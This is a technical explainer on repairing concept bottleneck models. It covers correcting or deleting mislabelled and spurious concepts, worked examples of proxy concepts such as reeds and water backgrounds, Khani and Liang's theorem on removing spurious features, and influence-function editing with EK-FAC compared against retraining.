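Statistics can show how stable a correlation is, but someone still has to decide whether the model should use it, given what the model is for. Dark corners might predict melanoma at every clinic in the dataset because all of them use similar equipment, but they would still be irrelevant to the diagnosis. Swelling in an arthritic knee may be a useful sign even if its link with severity differs between hospitals.

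### Choosing the repair

Correcting labels keeps the most information. Nápoles and colleagues consider re-annotation by experts the most solid way to resolve conflicting profiles, but warn that it is expensive and can introduce new disagreements. If the conflict comes from a missing concept, the remedy is to add that concept and label it for the whole dataset.

They instead dropped all 306 lesions with conflicting profiles, which left 705 but removed 136 of the 252 melanomas. The best CBM trained on the remaining lesions had a test accuracy of 90%, but always answering "not melanoma" would be nearly as accurate, because about 84% of those lesions are not melanomas. The researchers also removed conflicting lesions from the test set, so the result does not show how the model would do on the ambiguous lesions that a clinic has to diagnose.

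The second option was to drop only the non-melanomas with conflicting profiles, which left 841 lesions, including all 252 melanomas. The ceiling for this set is 100%, because each formerly conflicting profile now occurs only with melanoma. The paper gives 83.2%, which is 841 divided by the original 1,011. The dataset looks consistent because it no longer contains the harmless lesions that resemble melanomas, so a model trained on it is likely to raise more false alarms.

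Keeping the data and training robustly avoids these losses, but it only suits scattered errors, and sharpness-aware minimization recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost to them. The table sets out when each repair makes sense:

| Repair | Conditions that favour it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the labels | The concept belongs in the model, the image shows its true value, and a qualified person can check the suspect labels | Reviewers repeat the original annotators' mistakes |
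| Delete the concept | An expert judges it irrelevant to the task, images cannot show it, or annotators cannot agree on what it means | The model loses useful information, or other concepts stand in for the deleted one |
| Drop examples | The whole example is bad, such as a photograph with no bird, and many similar good examples remain | Rare but valid cases disappear |
| Keep the data and train robustly | Errors are few and scattered, checking them would cost too much, and no concept is spurious | Systematic errors remain, and the model learns them |

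## How deleting a concept changes predictions

The effect of deleting a concept on predictions depends on how much of the model is retrained. Setting the concept's weight in the label predictor f to zero, refitting f without the concept, and retraining the whole CBM without it can give three different models.

### The training problem before and after deletion

Hu and colleagues write the training of a sequential CBM as two problems. The concept predictor g minimises the concept loss L_C, summed over all photographs i and all k concepts j:

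minimise over g: Σ_i Σ_j L_C(g_j(x_i), c_ij)

The label predictor f then minimises the label loss L_Y on the predictions of g:

minimise over f: Σ_i L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i)

Now delete a set M of concepts. The sum over j skips the concepts in M, which gives a smaller concept predictor g′ and a smaller label predictor f′:

minimise over g′: Σ_i Σ_{j not in M} L_C(g′_j(x_i), c_ij)

minimise over f′: Σ_i L_Y(f′(g′(x_i)), y_i)

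Deleting the concept does not change the photographs or the final labels. If water predicted waterbirds before the deletion, it still does, and the water is still in the photographs that g′ takes as input. The new problem does not penalise f′ for using a substitute for the deleted concept.

### Three effects on the score

A linear f gives each class the score Σ_j w_j ĉ_j, where w_j is the weight of concept j. (The intercept counts as the weight of an input that always equals 1.) If w′ and ĉ′ are the values after retraining, the score changes by exactly

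−Σ_{j in M} w_j ĉ_j + Σ_{j not in M} (w′_j − w_j) ĉ_j + Σ_{j not in M} w′_j (ĉ′_j − ĉ_j)

The three terms are a lost contribution, a reweighting of the remaining concepts, and a shift in the predictions of g. Which of them occur depends on the method:

| What the person does | Lost contribution | Reweighting | Shift in g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the concept's weight to zero | Yes | No | No |
| Deletes the concept and refits only f | Yes | Yes | No |
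| Deletes the concept and retrains g and f | Yes | Yes | Yes |

SpuFix, a method for ordinary image classifiers from *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), is similar to the first row. It cancels a spurious component's positive contribution to a class's score and doesn't change the rest of the network.

The shift in g occurs because concepts usually share most of their network. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes the concept predictor as a classifier with many labels. For CUB, the paper's models send the summed gradients of all the concept losses back through the same image network. Deleting "water background" removes one term from the sum, so the shared layers no longer have to represent water unless it helps predict something else. Removing one of CUB's 112 terms may matter little, but removing one of Derm7pt's seven could matter more. For AwA2, the same paper uses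 image embeddings computed in advance, so only the layers above them can shift. If each concept had its own separately trained network, there would be no shift.

How far the shift in concept predictions spreads depends on the training method. In a sequential CBM, the shift also changes the weights of f′. In an independent CBM, it does not affect those weights, but f′ still receives the shifted predictions when the model is in use. In a joint CBM, the label loss can cause the remaining predicted concepts to encode information that the deleted concept used to provide.

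### A worked example

Suppose the task is to tell waterbirds (y = +1) from landbirds (y = −1), which are equally common. The concept "webbed feet" matches the label in 80% of photographs, and "water background" matches it in 95%. Both concepts are also coded as +1 or −1. They are independent given the label, and g predicts both perfectly.

With plenty of data, logistic regression gives each concept a weight equal to the log of its odds of matching the label:

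- webbed feet: ln(0.80 / 0.20) = ln 4 = 1.39
- water background: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94

The background has the larger weight, so it determines every prediction. A duck in a forest scores 1.39 − 2.94 = −1.55, and the model classifies it as a landbird. Accuracy is 95% overall but 0% in the minority group, the 5% of photographs where the background doesn't match the label.

After the deletion, the model predicts from the webbed-feet concept alone, and its accuracy is 80% both overall and in the minority group. Overall accuracy has fallen by 15 points because the background helped predict the label in this dataset. The deletion may still improve accuracy where the model will be used. If only half of the birds there are on a matching background, the original model is right 50% of the time and the repaired model 80%.

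Deleting the background concept doesn't change the weight of webbed feet in this example, because the example assumes that concepts are independent given the label, which real concepts seldom are.

### Adding a proxy

We now add a third concept, "reeds", which has the same value as the background in a random 90% of photographs and the opposite value in the rest. While the background is in the model, reeds get a weight of zero because they add no information about the bird beyond what the background provides.

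Without the background, reeds become useful. They match the label in 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of photographs, so a refitted f gives them a weight of ln(0.86 / 0.14) = 1.82. That is more than the 1.39 for webbed feet, so reeds now decide every case:

| Model | Weight of webbed feet | Weight of reeds | Overall accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background kept | 1.39 | 0 | 95% | 0% |
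| Background weight set to zero | 1.39 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Background deleted, f refitted | 1.39 | 1.82 | 86% | 10% |

In the minority group, the reeds concept indicates the correct class only in the 10% of cases where it differs from the background. Someone who compared the last two models by overall accuracy would choose the refitted one, even though refitting restored most of the original fault.

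Retraining g can have a similar effect even when the list contains no proxy. Suppose that after joint retraining, the "webbed feet" output follows the water in 40% of photographs, chosen at random, and the feet in the rest. Overall accuracy is then 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 80% = 86%, the same as with reeds, and minority accuracy is 0.6 × 80% = 48%. The output would still match the bird's real feet in about 91% of photographs, so its concept accuracy would look good.

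Removal alone can fail when the remaining concepts partly encode the removed one, which is one of two ways it can fail that Enouen and Galhotra name. Zeroing the weight on water worked here only because the weight on reeds was already zero. In a model that split its weight between water and reeds, zeroing the weight on water would leave the weight on reeds in place.

### When the model had ignored the good concept

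The other failure that Enouen and Galhotra describe is a model that relied so heavily on the removed concepts that it performs badly without them. A sparse f can cause this. If we add a penalty of 0.13 per unit of weight to the average logistic loss in the earlier model with only webbed feet and water, the best weights are 1.52 for water and exactly 0 for webbed feet. Once the model uses water, giving weight to webbed feet would reduce the loss by less than it would add to the penalty.

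This model still has 95% accuracy. Setting the background's weight to zero gives every bird a score of 0, so predictions are no better than chance and accuracy falls to 50%. Refitting f with the same penalty gives webbed feet a weight of 0.71 and raises accuracy to 80%. Refitting is therefore essential here, although it is harmful in the example with reeds.

Even without a sparsity penalty, a network can fail to learn to use the real feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves, for one simple task, that a spurious feature competes with the real one during training and eventually suppresses it. When the spurious correlation is as strong as possible, the spurious feature always dominates. In an ordinary network, there may then be no useful feature for a refitted last layer to use. A CBM with labels for webbed feet has some protection, since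 the concept loss trains g to recognise webbed feet whether or not f uses that concept.

### Zeroing a concept coded as 0 or 1

The coding of the concepts matters when someone zeroes a weight without refitting. In the example, a value of 0 lies halfway between water and no water. But most datasets code concepts as 1 for present and 0 for absent. The same logistic model, without reeds, then has the score

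2.77 × webbed feet + 5.89 × water − 4.33

Setting the weight of water to zero has the same effect as marking water as absent from every photograph. The highest possible score is then 2.77 − 4.33 = −1.56, so the model classifies every bird as a landbird and accuracy is 50%. Refitting the intercept solves the problem, as does replacing water with its average value of 0.5 instead of 0, which returns accuracy to 80%.

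Hu and colleagues prove that, for a linear f, removing a concept and fixing its value at zero give identical predictions. This is consistent with the example because their result compares two refitted models. They use this equivalence to keep the number of parameters constant, which their method requires to estimate the effect of a deletion without retraining.

### Deleting a mislabelled concept

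Deleting a mislabelled concept is different, because the concept belongs in the model. Suppose webbed feet are the only concept, and a random 20% of their values are wrong, both in the training labels and in the predictions that reach f at test time. A recorded value matches the final label if both the concept and its recording are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of photographs:

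| Choice | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Keep the wrong labels | 68% |
| Delete the concept | 50% |
| Correct the labels in training and the predictions at test time | 80% |

Deletion is the worst choice here, since a noisy concept still carries some information. Correction is the best, if someone can afford it.

The wrong values also reduce the concept's weight from 1.39 to ln(0.68 / 0.32) = 0.75. This doesn't change the predicted labels when there is only one concept, but it can when there are several. Suppose the model also uses "flat bill", a correctly labelled concept that matches the final label in 75% of photographs, independently of webbed feet given the label. Its weight is ln 3 = 1.10, which is larger than the weight of the noisy webbed feet, so the predicted label always follows the bill and accuracy is 75%. Deleting webbed feet leaves accuracy at 75%, although it makes the model's probabilities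 less informative. Correcting webbed feet raises accuracy to 80%, so unchanged accuracy after deletion doesn't show that the concept was useless.

### Khani and Liang's theorem

In these examples, deletion lowers overall accuracy because the deleted concept carried information that the others lacked. According to a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab, removing a spurious feature can also lower accuracy by damaging legitimate features, as when someone masks part of an image. Khani and Liang (2020) proved in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that accuracy can fall even when neither reason applies.

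They study linear regression under favourable conditions:

- The legitimate, or "core", features z determine the target exactly: y = θ*·z, with no noise.
- They also determine the spurious feature exactly: s = β*·z. So s adds no information, and deleting it leaves z untouched.
- The problem is overparameterized, meaning that there are fewer training examples than core features. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly.
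- Training picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. Khani and Liang choose this rule because earlier work showed that gradient descent tends towards such solutions.

Their simplest illustration has three core features and one training example, z = (1, 0, 0). The true rule is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The training example therefore has y = 2 and s = 1.

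Without s, the smallest weights that fit are (2, 0, 0), with a sum of squares of 4. With s available, the model can put a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, for a sum of only 2. Writing s in terms of the core features shows what each model has assumed about z₂ and z₃, which never varied in training:

| Rule | Weight of z₁ | Weight of z₂ | Weight of z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Model without s | 2 | 0 | 0 |
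| Model with s | 2 | 2 | −2 |

The model with s happens to be right about z₂ and badly wrong about z₃. Deleting s therefore raises the error for a group of test examples that vary mainly in z₂ and lowers it for a group that varies mainly in z₃. If z₂ and z₃ are uncorrelated, deletion does harm when the variance of z₂ is more than three times that of z₃. (The paper and the blog post both state these directions the wrong way round in their text, but the weights above are theirs.)

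The general result works in the same way. Let Π be the projection onto the directions in which the training examples vary, so that I − Π picks out the unseen directions. The weight on the spurious feature is

ŵ = β*ᵀΠθ* / (1 + β*ᵀΠβ*)

This is large when the spurious feature resembles the target in the training data. Both models are exact in the seen directions, so all their error comes from the unseen ones. There, the weights of the model without s are wrong by (I − Π)θ*, and those of the model with s are wrong by (I − Π)(θ* − ŵβ*). For a test group whose core features have second moments Σ = E[zzᵀ], squaring and subtracting gives

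error without s − error with s = 2ŵA − ŵ²B

where A = β*ᵀ(I − Π)Σ(I − Π)θ* and B = β*ᵀ(I − Π)Σ(I − Π)β*.

Deletion raises the error exactly when this is positive, which requires ŵ to have the same sign as A and a magnitude smaller than 2|A|/B. Deletion therefore does harm if the spurious feature resembles the target in the unseen directions much as it did in the seen ones, and helps if that resemblance disappears or reverses.

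Two corollaries show that deleting s is not guaranteed to help, even if different core features determine s and y or the dataset is balanced so that s and y are independent. For any pair of rules that determine s and y from at least four core features, except when s is just a multiple of y, Khani and Liang construct a training set and two test sets so that deletion helps on one test set and hurts on the other. But if someone could change s at test time without changing z, the worst-case error of the model with s would always be higher than the error of the model without it.

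The theorem applies to f only in some CBMs. On CUB, f has 112 inputs and nearly 5,000 training images, so it is not overparameterized in this sense. It would be if it had 2,000 machine-written concepts as inputs and only a few hundred training images. The image network inside g usually has far more parameters than training examples, but it isn't linear, so the theorem is at most an analogy for the shift in g.

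### Experiments on faces and comments

Khani and Liang then tested whether nonlinear models behave similarly. Using CelebA, they trained a small network to predict whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick. Its inputs were the pixels and a separate yes-or-no value for earrings, which served as the spurious feature. They used only 1,000 labelled photographs and averaged over 50 runs. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

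| Group | Share of photographs | With the earrings value | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 |
| All | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 |

Deleting the concept lowered overall accuracy by 1 point, but accuracy rose by 26 points for people wearing only earrings and fell by 11 for people wearing both. As in the bird example, accuracy fell for the groups that fit the correlation and rose for those that break it.

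Deletion removed only the direct record of the earrings. They were still visible in the photographs, so the "without" model could still have used them through the pixels, much as a CBM can still detect water after someone deletes "water background".

In toxic comment classification, the spurious features were 17 identity terms such as "gay" and "Muslim", which the researchers replaced with a neutral token. Overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. For comments containing "gay", accuracy fell by 40 points on toxic comments and rose by 19 points on non-toxic ones. Among non-toxic comments, the gap between the terms with the highest and lowest accuracy shrank from 20.5 points to 1.8.

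These results support the theorem less strongly than the CelebA results do, because its assumptions clearly fail here. Some comments are toxic about one group and harmless about another, so the identity term carries real information about toxicity. The researchers acknowledge this and also found biased labels, such as a comment marked toxic for saying that a user is gay.

More data should reduce the effect described by the theorem, because fewer directions remain unseen. A third experiment supports this. The network had to name the left-hand digit in a pair of handwritten digits, and the spurious feature was the label of the right-hand digit, which matched the left-hand one in 90% of cases. With 1,000 labelled examples, deleting that label lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1%, and the difference shrank as the training set grew. More data would not help in the bird example, where the weights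 are already calculated for unlimited data.

Khani and Liang also propose a way to recover the lost accuracy with unlabelled data. They use the model with the spurious feature to label 50,000 new examples, then train a model without that feature on these examples and the original data. On CelebA, the new model's accuracy was 83.2% overall and stayed at 58.7% for people wearing only earrings. But in their linear theory, the new model exactly reproduces the predictions of the model with the spurious feature, including its mistakes. If a concept was deleted because predictions should not depend on it, copying those predictions could defeat the purpose.

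### Later work on regularisation and lost information

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study linear regression with noisy targets and a spurious feature that the core features only partly determine. To measure reliance on the spurious feature, they pair it with an unrelated core feature, for example by putting a truck in front of a boat's blue background, and check whether the prediction still follows the original label, "boat".

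With far more examples than features and no penalty on large weights, reliance on spurious features is close to zero, but adding a penalty creates it. The penalty with the lowest error on data like the training set provably lies in a range where this reliance is positive and still rising. Tuning f's penalty on ordinary validation data may therefore select a model that depends on spurious concepts, and deleting those concepts will appear to make the model worse.

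*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label from features that are necessary but not sufficient for it. Word overlap between two sentences is an example of the second kind when the task is to decide how their meanings are related. Erasing word overlap from a language model's internal representation greatly reduced accuracy, while erasing punctuation hardly changed it. The paper's explanation is that word overlap combines with other features that the task needs, so erasing it also destroys the combination.

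*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) found that spurious features helped with some image classes and hurt with others, and warns against removing them completely without checking each class. This matters for CBMs because deleting a concept removes it for every class at once. A more limited edit would set the concept's weight to zero only for the classes where an expert considers it spurious.

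### Deleting one of several spurious concepts

Khani and Liang also showed that deleting one spurious feature can increase reliance on another. When two spurious features resemble each other in the training data, the model uses both to fit it, and deleting one increases the weight on the other, from 2/3 to 1 in their example. On CelebA, removing hair colour as an input lowered accuracy for people wearing only earrings from 37.0% to 33.3%.

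Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found the same problem in many methods for reducing reliance on spurious features. Their UrbanCars dataset contains images of city and country cars with two misleading cues, the background and a nearby object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each cue matches the type of car in 95% of training images. One method used labels for the background to give more weight to groups on which the model did badly. This reduced the loss in accuracy from 14.6 points to 4.2 when only the background was misleading, but increased it from 11.3 points to 26.9 when only the object was misleading.

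Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains how this can happen even if no weight grows. The model is the one in the bird example, with independent concepts and log-odds weights. Suppose the photographs also carry a watermark that matches the label 90% of the time, which gives it a weight of ln 9 = 2.20. No single concept can now outvote the other two, so the model follows the majority. The table shows accuracy after deleting the background and then the watermark:

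| Cues that match the label | Share of photographs | All concepts kept | Background deleted | Both deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background and watermark | 85.5% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Background only | 9.5% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Watermark only | 4.5% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Neither | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| All photographs | 100% | 96.7% | 90% | 80% |

In the group where the background matches the label but the watermark does not, the background and webbed feet together had outweighed the watermark. Deleting the background concept therefore lowers accuracy in this group from 80% to 0%. Alavi proves that in this model, accuracy in the worst group never falls as more spurious features are neutralised, although accuracy in other groups can. Worst-group accuracy may not rise until enough of these features are neutralised, and here it stays at 0% until the watermark is deleted too. The proof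 assumes that spurious features are independent given the label, so it does not cover proxies such as reeds.

Alavi also tested deep networks, using edited images in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label. Editing the images goes further than deleting a concept because it changes the pixels. On a version of Waterbirds with watermarks, neutralising the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3% to 93.5%. Neutralising both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

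In the same experiments, refitting only the last layer was enough for a pretrained network but not for one trained from scratch. On the Waterbirds images, a network pretrained on a large collection of photographs reached a worst-group accuracy of 95.7% when only the last layer was retrained and 98.2% when the whole network was. On pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial cues, the corresponding figures for a network trained from scratch were 19.0% and 71.3%. That network had never learned to represent the animals well. Pretraining does not guarantee that the background will be easy to separate from the object, however. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) reports that dropping background-focused units and refitting a linear layer helped with ResNet-50 but not with DINOv2, whose individual units probably mix the object with its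 background.

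## Estimating the effect of a deletion without retraining

The surest way to learn what a deletion does is to retrain the model without the concept, but this can be slow. On a single graphics card, Hu and colleagues needed 87 minutes to retrain a CUB model and more than four hours to retrain one for the knee X-rays. At that rate, testing the deletion of each of CUB's 112 concepts separately would take almost a week.

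Their method starts from the trained model and estimates where retraining would have moved its parameters. It uses influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s. Koh and Liang first applied them to machine learning in 2017 (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*).

### Deriving the influence function

The usual starting point, which *Under the Influence* (2026) also takes, is to ask how a model would change if someone removed one training example and retrained it. Let θ̂ be the trained parameters, which minimise the total loss R(θ) = Σ_i ℓ(z_i, θ) over all examples z_i. At the minimum, the gradient is zero:

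∇R(θ̂) = 0

Now add ε times the loss of one example, z_m. The new optimum θ_ε satisfies

∇R(θ_ε) + ε ∇ℓ(z_m, θ_ε) = 0

If ε is small, the change Δ = θ_ε − θ̂ is small too, so ∇R(θ_ε) is approximately ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. The term ∇R(θ̂) is zero, and we can evaluate the gradient of z_m at θ̂ instead of θ_ε with little error. That leaves HΔ + ε ∇ℓ(z_m, θ̂) ≈ 0, or

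Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z_m, θ̂)

Removing the example means setting ε to −1, so the estimate of the retrained parameters is θ̂ + H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z_m, θ̂). (The general derivation in the appendix of Hu and colleagues ends with a minus sign here, but their theorem for removing examples has the correct plus sign.)

For example, suppose a model consists of one number, its prediction of a bird's bill length, and training minimises half the sum of squared errors. The training data are bills of 1, 2, 3 and 10 cm, so the model predicts their mean, 4 cm. Each example contributes 1 to the Hessian, which is therefore 4, and the gradient for the 10 cm bill is 4 − 10 = −6. The estimated prediction without that bill is 4 − 6/4 = 2.5 cm, whereas retraining would give 2 cm.

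The estimate falls short because it uses the curvature of all four examples, although only three remain. Dividing by 3 instead gives 4 − 6/3 = 2 cm, the exact answer. This version, called a Newton step, uses the Hessian of the loss on the remaining examples. The two versions hardly differ when removing one example among thousands, but they can differ a lot when removing a large part of the data.

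### Matching the dimensions

The derivation compares two sets of parameters, which must be the same size. Deleting a concept violates this condition because the retrained concept predictor g has fewer outputs than the original, and the retrained label predictor f has fewer inputs.

Hu and colleagues solve this by padding the retrained g. The last layer of g is a matrix with one row of weights per concept. For each deleted concept, they insert a row of zeros where its weights were. The padded model has the same number of parameters as the original, makes the same predictions for the remaining concepts as the retrained model, and outputs 0 for the deleted ones. After estimating the padded model's parameters, they remove the rows of zeros.

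This works directly if g passes raw scores to f. If g first converts scores to probabilities, a score of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, so the code has to set that probability to 0 after the conversion.

### The step for the concept predictor

Write the concept loss as L_keep + L_del, where L_del is the part that comes from the deleted concepts. Hu and colleagues estimate the new concept predictor with one Newton step on the part that remains:

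ĝ − H_keep⁻¹ ∇L_keep(ĝ)

The original ĝ minimised the sum of the two losses, so their gradients cancel at ĝ, and ∇L_keep(ĝ) = −∇L_del(ĝ). The estimate is therefore also

ĝ + H_keep⁻¹ ∇L_del(ĝ)

The estimated change in the parameters depends on the gradient of the deleted concept's loss. Suppose the loss on the remaining concepts is lowest when a shared parameter is 1, with a curvature of 9, and the loss on the deleted concept is lowest at 2, with a curvature of 1. Training on all the concepts gives the curvature-weighted average, 1.1. The gradient of the deleted concept's loss there is 1.1 − 2 = −0.9. Dividing it by the remaining concepts' curvature and adding the result to 1.1 gives an estimate of 1.1 − 0.9/9 = 1.0, which is where the loss on the remaining concepts is lowest.

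If every concept has its own network, the deleted concept's loss doesn't depend on the parameters of the others. Its gradient with respect to them is zero, so the remaining concepts do not move. Little also happens if the shared network fits every concept label almost perfectly, because each concept's gradient is then close to zero. (This assumes that the calculation includes damping, a small constant that the researchers add to the curvature in every direction.)

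The code has to overwrite the deleted concept's row with zeros, or f would continue to receive predictions of that concept. The formula doesn't do this by itself. The remaining loss doesn't depend on the row, so H_keep has no curvature in those directions and has no inverse. Damping makes H_keep invertible but leaves the old row unchanged.

### The step for the label predictor

The label predictor f now receives different inputs, including a 0 for each deleted concept. If f is linear, a 0 adds nothing to any class's score, so setting a concept to 0 has the same effect as removing it.

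The original f̂ was optimal for the original concept predictions, so its gradient was zero. With the edited predictions ḡ(x), the gradient is no longer zero, and another Newton step estimates the new optimum:

f̂ − H_f⁻¹ Σ_i ∇L_Y(f̂(ḡ(x_i)), y_i)

The paper's theorem calculates H_f from the edited concept predictions, but its algorithm uses the original ones. This can matter a great deal. Recall the bird model with webbed feet, a water background and reeds, in which f gave reeds no weight until someone deleted the background. The table compares the weights after refitting f with the results of a single step, assuming unlimited data and no damping:

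| Method | Weight of webbed feet | Weight of reeds |
|---|---|---|
| Refit f | 1.39 | 1.82 |
| One step, Hessian from edited concepts | 0.62 | 1.77 |
| One step, Hessian from original concepts | 1.39 | 14.91 |

The original model was very confident about most photographs, so its loss had little curvature and the step based on that curvature was far too long. Damping would shorten the step. All three models still classify every bird by the reeds, so they are equally accurate. Comparing only their accuracy would miss the large differences in their weights. The example also shows that an accurate edit reproduces the faults of retraining, including reliance on a proxy.

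We have little reason to estimate f, because it is a single linear layer and can be refit exactly and quickly. Hu and colleagues say in their appendix that retraining it directly is more practical and accurate. We can edit g, run it on the training images and refit f on its outputs.

### A weak guarantee

Hu and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between the edited g and the retrained one. It assumes that the concept loss is convex, which is not true of a deep network. They describe the bound as growing linearly with the number of deleted concepts, |M|, but one of its two terms grows at least with the square of |M|. The other term is

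C|M| / (σ′ + δ) + C|M| / (σ + δ)

where C is the size of the largest gradient of any one concept's loss, δ is the damping, and σ′ and σ are the smallest curvatures of the remaining loss and the full loss.

Under the same assumptions, the unedited g is at most C|M| / (σ′ + δ) from the retrained one. This bound is smaller than the one for the edited model, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that editing g is better than leaving it alone, and the case for editing depends on experiments.

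### Correcting labels and changing examples

The same approach covers the other repairs. To correct a concept label, the method subtracts the gradient for the wrong label and adds the gradient for the right one:

ĝ − H⁻¹ Σ (∇L_C(corrected label) − ∇L_C(wrong label))

The sum covers only the corrected labels. The numbers of concepts and examples stay the same, so the method needs no padding. It then updates f for the new concept predictions, as it does after a deletion.

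To remove whole examples, the method adds H⁻¹ times their gradients to ĝ, as in the bill-length example. The label predictor f needs two adjustments, because it loses training examples and receives slightly different concept predictions for the rest. For the first adjustment, the theorem in *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* sums the gradients of the remaining examples. This reverses the sign, so f changes as if it had been trained on extra copies of the unwanted examples. The proof in the appendix and the later version by Lin and colleagues sum the gradients of the removed examples instead. To add examples, the later version subtracts H⁻¹ times their gradients.

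### Making the Hessian manageable with EK-FAC

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. The concept predictor that Hu and colleagues edit is based on ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million parameters, so its Hessian would have more than 100 trillion entries. The Hessian may also have no inverse, because the loss of a deep network can be flat or curve downwards in some directions.

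They therefore use an approximation called EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It has four parts:

1. It replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which they calculate from products of the gradients of individual examples. This matrix never has negative curvature, and adding damping makes it invertible.
2. It ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own, smaller matrix.
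3. It approximates each layer's matrix as a combination of two much smaller ones. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 500 outputs, this reduces 250 billion entries to 1.25 million.
4. It uses the two small matrices to find a set of independent directions, then measures the average squared gradient along each one. Inverting the matrix now only requires dividing by one number per direction.

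The fourth part is the eigenvalue correction. Without it, the curvature in each direction would be a product of two numbers taken from the small matrices. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes the corrected values as the best possible for the chosen directions. Researchers first developed the correction to speed up training, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) later used it to make influence estimates practical for much larger networks.

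### Edited and retrained models compared

Hu and colleagues tested concept deletion by removing one random concept from OAI and ten random concepts from CUB, with five random seeds. They also tested CelebA, with 32 attributes as concepts and 8 as final labels. The table shows F1 scores for the final label and times in minutes:

| Dataset | F1, retrained | F1, edited with EK-FAC | F1, edited without EK-FAC | Time to retrain | Time to edit with EK-FAC |
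|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAI | 0.8448 | 0.8403 | 0.8214 | 258.84 | 2.36 |
| CUB | 0.7811 | 0.7787 | 0.7579 | 87.21 | 0.59 |
| CelebA | 0.3776 | 0.3761 | 0.3609 | 355.85 | 2.48 |

EK-FAC made the edits more accurate as well as faster. The researchers suggest that the unapproximated Hessian is close to having no inverse, which makes the calculation unstable.

According to these figures, editing was about 110 to 150 times as fast as retraining and took less than 1% of the time. The savings are much smaller in the paper's text, where editing is said to take 22–30% of the retraining time in one passage and to be more than three times faster in another. Lin and colleagues report a speed-up of over 100 times for their main results and more than three times for larger edits.

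Lin and colleagues repeated the test with their own version and added Derm7pt, where the edited model scored 0.7609 and the retrained one scored 0.7697. This gap of 0.0088 is the largest among the four datasets. Derm7pt's short concept list may explain the difference.

The small gaps on the other datasets are weak evidence that the edits were accurate. On CUB, Lin and colleagues put the F1 score before any deletion at about 0.780, so deleting ten random concepts and retraining hardly changed it. A method that left g unchanged and refitted f might have scored as well, but Hu and colleagues do not report that comparison. The edit without EK-FAC scored 0.7579, so it probably lowered the score more than the deletion itself did.

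The scores also varied between runs, with a reported spread for the retrained models of 0.0191 on OAI and 0.0350 on CelebA, several times the gap between editing and retraining. Models with similar scores can also make different predictions. Two models that each classify 78% of birds correctly could disagree on as many as 44% of them, so a fair test would compare their predictions image by image.

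Random deletions are also easier to estimate than the deletions people usually want to make. A spurious concept is worth deleting because the model relies on it, so its weight in f is likely to be large. Deleting it therefore moves f much further from the original, which makes a single step less accurate. When Hu and colleagues deleted between 2 and 20 concepts in a further test on CUB, the edited model's F1 score was generally within about 0.0025 of the retrained model's, but they note exceptions for concept deletion. Lin and colleagues report that the edited and retrained models diverged slightly as the number of deleted concepts grew.

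### Ranking concepts by influence

Editing is well suited to comparing many possible deletions. Each edit takes 0.59 minutes, so trying all 112 CUB concepts would take a little over an hour. Hu and colleagues ranked the concepts by how much performance fell when they deleted each one alone, once by editing and once by retraining. Nine of the ten most influential concepts under retraining were also in the top ten under editing.

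They then deleted concepts from each end of the ranking. Deleting the ten most influential lowered the F1 score by more than 0.025, while deleting the ten least influential changed it by less than 0.005. The F1 scores of the edited and retrained models always differed by less than 0.005. The error from editing instead of retraining was therefore at most a fifth of the effect of deleting the most influential concepts, but it could have been as large as the effect of deleting the least influential ones.

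Lin and colleagues interpret the small effect of the least influential concepts as a sign that their method isolates uninformative concepts and so prevents the model from relying too much on spurious features. The conclusion about spurious features doesn't follow. A concept with no effect on accuracy may be redundant, but a spurious concept that the model relies on will usually have a large effect, at least on test data with the same bias as the training data. In the bird example, water would rank as the most influential concept.

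A ranking based on single deletions also misses proxies. Deleting reeds has no effect while the background is in the model, so reeds would rank last, even though they determine every prediction once the background is deleted. Anyone using influence to choose deletions should therefore recalculate it after each deletion, and still ask an expert which influential concepts belong in the model.

### Removing injected noise and editing repeatedly

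Lin and colleagues also tested whether editing could undo errors they had added to CUB's training data. They corrupted the data in three ways: flipping the values of 10% of the concepts in some photographs, giving 10% of the photographs false species labels, and flipping 10% of individual concept labels. They trained a model on each corrupted dataset, then removed the errors by editing or retraining.

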